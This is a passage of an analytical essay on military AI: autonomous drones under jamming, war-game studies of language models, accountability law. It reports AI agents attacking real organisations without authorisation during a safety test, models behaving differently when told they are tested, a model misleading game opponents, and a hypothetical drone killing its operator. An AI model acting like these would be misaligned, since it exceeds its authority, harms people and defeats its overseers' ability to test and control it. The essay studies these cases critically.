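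Limiting autonomous attacks to equipment avoids most of this, and the narrower version of Ukraine's rule comes close to such a limit. But a crew may still be climbing out of a damaged vehicle with their hands up when the next drone arrives. The software could also be designed not to attack in uncertain cases, but this would spare many soldiers who are still fighting, which an army that is losing ground will not like.

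### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Jamming gave both armies a practical reason to stop relying on a pilot. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, blocking the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the drone would deliver a signal 10,000 times stronger than a pilot's transmitter of equal power ten kilometres away. The drone also drops behind trees and buildings as it dives, which weakens the pilot's signal further. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few seconds of the flight, when the pilot needs it most.

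Dense jamming and air defences long kept both sides from systematically using aircraft or drones against supply routes behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*.

The first remedy for jamming was to automate the last part of the flight. A pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on it after the link fails. In August 2026 this was still the only use of machine vision that Meduza described as widespread. A person still chooses the target, but only if the pilot can see it before the jamming starts. A jammer with a longer range forces the pilot to choose earlier in the flight and from further away, where a tank may be a few grey dots on the screen. Beyond some distance the pilot cannot see any targets, and the crew can only specify an area and a type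 of object.

Jamming can also disrupt navigation by blocking satellite positioning. The terrain images on the Zaporizhzhia module were one way around this. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes a Jetson computer in one version of Russia's long-range Geran-2 drone serves a similar purpose and may also recognise targets. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of Ukraine made a stronger claim about another Russian drone, the MS001, which he said "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" (Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). The presence of a Jetson computer does not prove his claim, as the Zaporizhzhia evidence illustrates.

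Both sides also fly piloted drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, and the pilot has to stay at the other end. Drone pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, so an autonomous weapon that lets its crew launch it and leave may save their lives. A pilot can also fly only one cabled drone at a time, while a few people could launch dozens of autonomous ones.

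These are good military reasons, and they make it hard to follow a rule that someone must always be able to stop the weapon. Such a rule requires a working link, and the enemy spends heavily on breaking links. An army could instead have its drones turn back or crash harmlessly when they lose contact, but the enemy could then defeat them with a jammer alone, so neither side is likely to accept this for its main attack drones. (The treaty proposals that would require human control are discussed below.)

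No one has shown that fully autonomous attacks are happening on a large scale in Ukraine. Dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). But a drone sold as "autonomous" may do anything from tracking a target that a pilot chose to searching for one itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make the drone, told NPR that AI gives an army an advantage against a stronger enemy and "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he offered no measurement to support the figure. NPR also reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

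### Tests in Crimea and a Russian swarm project

Ukraine has continued its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy had just dismissed as defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza noted that nobody had reported deaths from these systems by late August. The tests would comply with a ban on autonomous attacks on personnel if the drones attacked only equipment, such as radars or parked aircraft, but their targets are not publicly known.

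Fedorov is a well-placed source but also an enthusiast. In September he announced the "Army of Robots", an initiative that aims to replace people on the battlefield, according to *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026). His enthusiasm makes his account weaker evidence that the tests worked than a minister's reluctant admission would be.

Anthropic, an American AI company, gave an unusually detailed account of the Russian side in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which describes misuse of its Claude models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concerned conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one of the Russian cases, developers used Claude Code, a programming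 tool, to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones.

According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), their design went well beyond the propane-tank detector. The drones were to share a memory and keep coordinating if some of them were lost. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base, and other software would steer the drone into its target and give the command to detonate. The onboard model could select targets without human involvement, and its target classes included "person". The developers had also trained a classifier on captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy", with Russian systems listed as friendly.

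The Insider mentions no category for civilians. If there was none, the software could protect Russian equipment but couldn't represent a person who belonged to neither army. The developers could have added a civilian category, or made the drones ignore anything that resembled neither side's equipment. But a "person" category would also need a test to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the published description doesn't include one.

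Anthropic could see what the developers asked its models to write, so its account of the software is probably reliable, but it provides less evidence of whether the weapon would have worked. The developers had a simulator and a rented server with graphics processors, and there is no public evidence that a swarm ever flew. They claimed to have funding from the Russian Defence Ministry and a state research fund, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic concluded that they were a small freelance group with both civilian and military clients, and apparent ties to a regional university and a federal research centre. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them contained only ordinary work unrelated to weapons.

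Anthropic blocked the accounts, but the group had been saving its results in its own files and could continue with a model on a rented server, where no AI company would see the work. Export controls on hardware can also be evaded. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but acknowledges that resellers offer it widely. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, three years after the West restricted such exports.

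## AI models in simulated crises and tests

The Russian swarm design would have let a small language model decide whether a drone attacked. American planners already consult a much larger one, Claude, through the Maven Smart System. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI and its partners to build Thunderforge, in which language models draft operations plans and test them in simulated battles. No state is known to let such a model decide on its own to use force, and Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons (discussed below). But a model with no formal authority can still influence a war by proposing plans to a hurried commander.

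Researchers have put general-purpose AI models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded their choices. These experiments leave out the object-recognition errors that attack drones make, because the researchers tell the model what each target is.

### The first war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had off-the-shelf language models control eight imaginary nations in simulated crises, and scored how far each nation's actions escalated the conflict. Several models tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne (2026) in *AI Arms and Influence*, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

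*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier version of that work, reports more mixed results. People's and models' answers overlapped a good deal. How aggressive the model was depended partly on whether the researchers asked it to write out the players' discussion or just state their moves.

In one early game, however, the AI team was more cautious than the human team. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), each team played the US National Security Council. China invaded Taiwan in the AI team's game but backed down against the human team, which had been more aggressive from the start. Each team played only one game, but the results show that the less aggressive player does not always get the more peaceful outcome.

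### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran a much more detailed experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. Once a model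 chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would raise its action one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games, by Payne's count, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models differed a good deal:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
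|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions were only threats of a larger attack. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, so Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war.

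No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

The models' written reasoning often resembled a strategy textbook. In a game against its own copy, Claude wrote that any further escalation "risks catastrophic outcomes", then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, arguing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Claude also misled its opponents. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range, where conventional war turned nuclear, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases.

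In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. As a deadline approached, it became far more aggressive. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini threatened to launch everything at the other side's cities unless that side stopped fighting. The law of war forbids such a threat if its main purpose is to terrorise civilians.

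The models' written reasons may not explain their choices. Payne had them write their assessments before choosing, so that the text could influence the action. But without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position accurately and did nothing about it.

### Models or rules?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won the game by gaining enough territory. A player that made a concession therefore lost more territory than one that neither escalated nor conceded. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the published rules deducted no points for civilian deaths. Under these rules, it is not very surprising that no model conceded anything.

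The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players read that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that their allies would desert them if they backed down. A model will look warlike if it follows a warlike briefing. Payne also did not have humans play the same game, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better.

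*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this objection by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players found ways out of the crisis both before and after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

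League and Dawson suspect that AI escalation comes more from the game's objectives than from the models. Other researchers blame the training texts, which contain much more writing about threats and deterrence than about compromise. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and they say they cannot tell whether the free choice of aims or the free choice of moves made the difference. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could separate the two effects.

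Their explanation is plausible, but it would not reassure an army. Commanders nearly always give their staff an objective, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one. If such an objective is enough to produce nuclear strikes in a game, the people who write the instructions have a lot of influence over what the model recommends. They could also use it to encourage restraint, for example by stating which losses would make victory worthless.

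Running more games won't correct a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, the AI player running France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game, apparently because it was repeating history. A model that repeats history may be least useful in a new kind of crisis.

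### Tests on the law of war

In the simplest tests, researchers ask a model to help with something illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98 per cent. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses 519 prompts based on American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and ethics. It measures accuracy as well as refusals, which matters because a model that refused every question about targeting could not help an officer trying to obey the law. The 21 models tested varied substantially in how well they followed the rules.

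Few real orders are openly illegal. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's method to study which targets models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulated air wars in three regions. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, taking up to three actions per country per turn. The 30 possible actions included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, strikes on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and strikes on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

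Every model attacked civilian sites in some runs. Llama did so in two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. These rates did not clearly differ by region. Drinkall used past attacks to assign a number of civilian deaths to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Civilian strikes look less frequent when measured per decision than per run. Six countries each choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices in a run. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum, and Gemini averaged 0.9, or about 0.4 per cent. But a staff officer who recommended bombing a hospital once in every few hundred suggestions would be dismissed. The menu also labelled the targets plainly, so mistaken identity does not explain the models' choices.

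The models Drinkall tested are now old, and he does not claim that they predict how a model adapted for military use would behave, but his results are still useful to compare with the refusal tests. GPT-4o refused nearly every openly illegal request in those tests, yet in Drinkall's study it chose to attack a civilian site in about one run in three. Refusing forbidden requests and avoiding forbidden actions seem to be partly separate skills, so an army that tested only refusals would learn little about which actions a model would choose.

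Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured this effect in 20 newer models. Each model played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and scored its willingness from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

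Scores fell for all 20 models, from an average of about 21 to 7. One version of Gemini dropped from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims became the most influential for 12 afterwards, mainly because the models gave success less weight. Chupilkin notes that this does not establish deception. The added sentence was also unusually blunt, and the facts were described to the models only as "high" or "low". Even so, an army that tells a model it is in a safety test may measure behaviour that the model will not show in the field.

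### When both sides automate

Two automatic systems can produce a war that neither owner wanted, even if each does what its owner asked. Suppose two navies let software answer attacks on their drones. Navy A's software replies with 1.5 times the force used against it, to discourage further attacks, while Navy B's replies with only 0.8 times. Each full round multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, even though B always answers with less force than it suffered. If a round takes 15 seconds, the attacks are about six times as large after two and a half minutes and 38 times as large after five. The exchange dies down only if the two navies' multipliers have a product below one. Neither navy can check this in advance, because each keeps its setting secret.

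Real forces run out of missiles, and few replies are so proportional. The example still illustrates why a cautious setting on one side is not enough, and why an officer who needs five minutes to understand the situation may act too late.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem in a 2020 war game. Human players represented China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other, all with autonomous weapons and AI advisers. Junichi Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, describes the moves. The decisive exchange went as follows:

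1. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans could not work out what this was meant to achieve, and the blockade failed.
2. China turned to submarine warfare against shipping and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
3. Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down. Nobody had died yet.
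4. Japan and the United States decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board.
5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a game run for a study. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, said, "The first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature." She concluded that the machines had escalated in ways people "couldn't manage".

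Speed matters less in Fukuda's account. People on the American and Japanese side made the first decision that led to deaths, and they had time to think about it. The machines contributed in other ways. China's AI recommended a move that the other side could not interpret, and both sides found it easy to attack uncrewed vessels and aircraft. China may have regarded those attacks as minor, while its opponents saw a series of provocations.

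RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. But in RAND's game, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. An armed force that fears losing the initiative may therefore hand more decisions to software even if it understands the danger.

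This was one game, and its players might have behaved differently the next day. A larger set of crisis games from 2023 produced contrary evidence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) randomly varied how much AI the rival power appeared to have, and its *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategy. But those games tested how people respond to a rival's AI, and did not pit two automatic systems against each other.

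In Payne's games between identical models, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. These results suggest that whether two automated forces escalate may depend heavily on which models their governments bought, but each model played itself only once.

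### Models that exceed their instructions

The best-known story of a military AI attacking its operator is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Newspapers reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

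The story is a fair example of an unintended goal, the third cause of failure described in section one. It does not show how often such goals arise, or that a competent team would train a drone that way.

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. AISI knows of no harm from these instances.

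The test conditions made this more likely. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. The tasks were also set up wrongly and had no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, according to Cyber Daily. The agents went beyond what anyone had authorised, but they did not defy a direct order, because the testers had not thought it necessary to tell them to avoid manipulating people.

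Impossible tasks are common in war too, and the excuse that no instruction prohibited an action would carry little weight in an army. A platoon ordered to take a hill does not need a separate order to leave the village below alone, and a system that needs one for every such case is hard to command.

In October AISI published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This resembles the gap between GPT-4o's refusals and its choice of targets. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Chupilkin's results make it hard to know how much of the improvement would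 remain outside a test.

Adding more agents to check one another's work does not necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with cooperating teams on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely than the single agents, even though developers had trained each agent to behave safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the effect psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

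Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably fix this. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. None of the tasks involved weapons, and a military team would include people, who might notice what the agents ignored. But people also let problems through, as they did before the strike on the school in Minab.

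## Whether anyone can be held responsible

Armed forces have punished very few people over the incidents described so far. The US Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg from command, but no punishment is publicly known for the Tornado shootdown, the school in Minab or the men whom Lavender wrongly marked. One explanation is that governments protect their own personnel. For future weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a more troubling possibility, that there may be nobody a court could fairly punish once a machine really chooses its own targets.

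### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft flown by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not mistaken them for fighters. It has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here they would have nobody to charge:

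1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, in the typical case, nobody can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. The programmers cannot. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. Even if they did not, they could neither predict nor control what it learned from experience. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom nobody blames for what their grown children do.
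3. The commander cannot, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it does. The more it chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the person who sent it.
4. The machine cannot, because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and the suffering must be real enough that people would owe the offender compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Damaging a robot does not achieve that.
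5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that a machine could choose freely enough to excuse its commander but not freely enough to deserve blame, as already happens with child soldiers. A child soldier makes choices that his commander does not control, yet he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to remain in this condition for the foreseeable future. He adds that if one ever became capable of real suffering, armies would have to mourn it as they mourn soldiers, and would lose their main reason for building it.

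The comparison with child soldiers suggests an answer to Sparrow. International law holds adults responsible for sending children to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using children under 15, and the prosecution did not need to show that he controlled each shot they fired. Courts could punish commanders under a similar rule for using a forbidden kind of machine. This fits Sparrow's conclusion that such machines should not be used, but it weakens his claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they do.

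Sparrow did not think that the weapons of 2007 raised the problem, and likened them to long-range artillery. He expected it to arrive with machines that form and revise their own goals. He also doubted that human approval would prevent it for long, since faster combat and jammed radio links would push armies to do without it. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that labels each object as friend or foe. (The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only such a label.)

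### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow defends his first premise on grounds of respect and deterrence. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Elke Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs, similarly treats responsibility as something owed to the people affected. Schwarz complains that the debate has narrowed to making systems comply with the law, although not everything lawful is ethical.

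The premise is hard to accept as an absolute rule. Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would kill 100 civilians and machines would kill 20. The 80 people who would survive have a strong reason to prefer the machines, even if nobody could answer for the 20 deaths. But the number might rise, because a government that never has to answer for its machines' mistakes has less reason to pay for better sensors or to keep the machines away from towns. The premise is more convincing as a strong reason against such weapons, though a large and well-documented saving of lives could outweigh it.

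Sparrow accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He objects to a weapon only if there is typically nobody to blame for the harm it causes.

### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow excuses programmers only if they were not negligent, and negligence covers many cases. The developers of the attack drones described above choose the training images, the labels and the confidence threshold. Parents have nothing like this control over a child. Developers can also test many copies of a drone before releasing it, which parents cannot do with a child. If the developers warned the buyer about a fault, responsibility passes to the buyer rather than disappearing.

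The main dispute is therefore about the commander. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the consequences, including for the precautions taken beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who reports this argument in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, disagrees. Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for artillery, since a commander who orders a barrage takes the risk that some shells will land off target and must answer for the people they kill. But Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are different because they can choose.

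Not choosing an autonomous weapon's individual targets does not obviously excuse the commander who launches it. A man who releases a tiger in a market is clearly to blame, even though he does not choose whom it kills. If a weapon is so unpredictable that nobody can say what it will attack, launching it near civilians is reckless. If it is fairly predictable, the commander can weigh the risk as with any other weapon. Perhaps nobody deserves blame when a well-tested, carefully used weapon makes a rare and surprising mistake, but the same is true when a carefully maintained shell has a faulty fuse.

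This reply works less well for Sparrow's own example, in which the aircraft kills the soldiers for a reason of its own. A commander who had used it for years without trouble might have had no reason to suspect it would do this. Such machines seemed remote in 2007, but less so after the July 2026 test in which AI agents attacked real organisations without authorisation. After that test, though, anyone who would put similar models in a weapon has been warned that they might behave this way.

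Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must always be responsible and propose that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to be the one, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would answer Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly, since the officer would have consented. It also fits Sparrow's requirement that someone "accept responsibility" or be capable of being held responsible. But consent does not create guilt, so the proposal suits resignations and dismissals better than criminal trials. A general who signs for 10,000 drones may deserve to lose his job when one kills a family, but imprisoning him would resemble punishing a volunteer in place of the offender.

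*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and maintains that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

### Weapons that extend their user's will

Some definitions of meaningful human control imply that nobody may ever use a weapon in a fully autonomous mode. Wood (2025) disagrees in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use autonomous systems to extend their will rather than replace it.

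For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy radar trucks at an air base that she knows contains no civilians. She has decided what to attack, where and why, and the drone carries out her decision even after its radio link fails. If she sends the same drone, also out of contact, to search a district and attack whatever looks valuable, she has left most of the decision to the software.

Wood's distinction focuses on the commander's decision before launch, where most of the control lies in practice. It is less helpful when the drone at the air base hits a school bus. The commander did not intend that, so she is responsible only if she accepted too great a risk of it, which again depends on what she knew.

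### What the criminal law would do

The drone in the opening example, which lost its link and mistook the farm workers' tractor for an armoured vehicle, can show how the law treats each person. Suppose that a captain launched it and a colonel commanded the captain. The likely results depend heavily on what they knew:

| | The maker warned that the software confuses tractors with armour; the captain launched anyway | Nobody tested it on farmland, and the captain never asked | Farmland tests went well, and the captain checked the area carefully |
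|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, for a war crime | Possible if recklessness is enough; doubtful under Article 30 | Unlikely, though discipline is possible | No |
| Colonel, for the captain's crime | Possible if the captain committed one | Very unlikely | No |
| State | Yes | Probably | Disputed; yes under Crootof's proposal |
| Maker | Difficult, because it gave a warning | Possible if it hid a known danger | Unlikely |

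Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" for most crimes. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The captain meant to hit armoured vehicles, and even after the warning he knew only that the drone might hit a tractor.

Other tribunals have been less strict. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that international law usually treats a war crime as "willful" if the person acted intentionally or recklessly. In the ICRC's commentary, a reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The captain who ignored the warning was reckless in this sense. The captain who never asked was negligent. Under the commentary, negligence is not willful, but it is grounds for at least disciplinary punishment.

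The number of drones launched complicates this. If each drone has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a farm vehicle, a captain who launches one can say he did not expect it. An army that launches 200 can expect about four such attacks, and the chance of at least one is 98 per cent. Its leaders know that civilians will die through misidentification, though not which civilians or on which day. A prosecutor could argue that this knowledge meets the test of Article 30, but courts try people for particular attacks, and each attack, considered alone, was likely to be lawful.

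The distinction between recklessness and negligence also matters for Minab. An officer who failed to notice that the data was old was negligent, and would probably face discipline at most. If Cohen's sources are right that commanders bypassed warnings about old data to save time, a prosecutor could argue that the commanders had accepted the risk. But the commanders would still need to have known more than that some entry on a long list might be wrong.

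Article 28 makes a commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It therefore covers carelessness that Article 30 does not. But Crootof points out that it presupposes a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander also cannot punish a drone, or call it back once its link is lost. The colonel could therefore be liable under Article 28 only if the captain committed a crime.

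The responsibility gap should shrink as a weapon is used. After the drone hits the first tractor, the captain and the colonel both know about the fault, and launching the same drone over the same fields would be reckless. But the gap shrinks only if armies tell their officers about accidents and known faults, which the US Army failed to do with the Patriot. If inquiries are kept secret, the next commander can truthfully say he did not know about the fault.

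### Making states and companies pay

A state can be responsible under international law for acts it did not intend. The drone belonged to the state's army, so its acts count as the state's acts even though the link was broken. This holds whether lawyers compare the drone to a weapon or to a soldier. If the attack violated the law of war, the state owes the victims' side full reparation, which may include compensation, an apology or both. The dispute in the table's last column arises because a state that took every feasible precaution can argue that it did not violate the law.

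Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. She calls these violations "war torts", an international equivalent of torts in ordinary law. A tort is a wrong, distinct from a crime, for which the injured person can claim compensation without proving an evil motive. Domestic courts already apply strict liability to dangerous animals and unusually hazardous activities.

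Strict liability would also change states' incentives. Suppose a state launches 1,000 drones and, despite reasonable care, ten of them kill civilians. If the state is liable only for carelessness, it owes nothing, so liability gives it no financial reason to launch fewer. Under strict liability, it must pay for all ten attacks and may decide that some flights are not worth the risk.

States sometimes pay compensation while denying blame. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. The United States settled for $61.8 million in 1996 without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states might accept liability more readily if it did not brand them as criminals. *War Torts*, a second article by Crootof (2022), extends the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks, because civilians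 harmed in lawful attacks currently have no right to compensation.

The proposal deals with the careful captain better than criminal law does, but it would be hard to enforce. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could sue on behalf of victims, but powerful states would have to agree to it. In 2016 China, France, Russia and the United States all refused the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Payments might also be too small to change how states behave. The United States paid civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq about $32 million between 2001 and spring 2007, or five to six million dollars a year. A rich state could treat such sums as a small cost of killing people, unless prosecutions continued alongside the payments, as Crootof intends.

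Holding the maker responsible is harder still. A programmer who deliberately made a drone attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime, but one who wrote poor software would not be. In civil cases, American contractors have a strong defence under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies. It protects a company that built equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government of dangers that only the company knew about. The manufacturer in the example says that the army never asked for tests on farmland. That would be a weak excuse if the manufacturer's engineers had seen the software mistake tractors for armoured vehicles and had not told the army.

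### When nobody sees the attack

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argued on 13 November 2026, just before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, that existing law fails once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. From then on, only choices made before launch can count towards liability, and those choices specify a category of target rather than a particular one. If the drone then kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching, its commander is unlikely to be prosecuted. He thinks the draft text under discussion in Geneva would not solve this, and it gives technology companies no responsibility. He wants a binding treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build these systems.

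He is right about the captain who took care, and largely right about the one who never asked. His main example is less convincing. He asks of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, "Who intended those deaths?" But people apparently chose a gas station as the target. If it served no military purpose and they knew that, they intended to attack a civilian object, which is a crime under the Rome Statute even if the drone then hits the wrong wall. The obstacle to justice in that case is finding and arresting the Russians who programmed the drone.

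He also says that nobody can verify what a jammed drone detected, even after the strike. That is often true, because the explosion usually destroys an attack drone's records. But Ukrainian investigators recovered readable code from the drones used against Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require states to keep a copy of each drone's software, settings and orders, which would show what a commander had set it to attack even if the video was lost.

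Company liability would need limits. The firm that trained the target-recognition software made choices that affected who died. Nvidia, whose general-purpose computer the Russians obtained through resellers, had much less influence on that. A rule that treated the two companies alike would be unfair.

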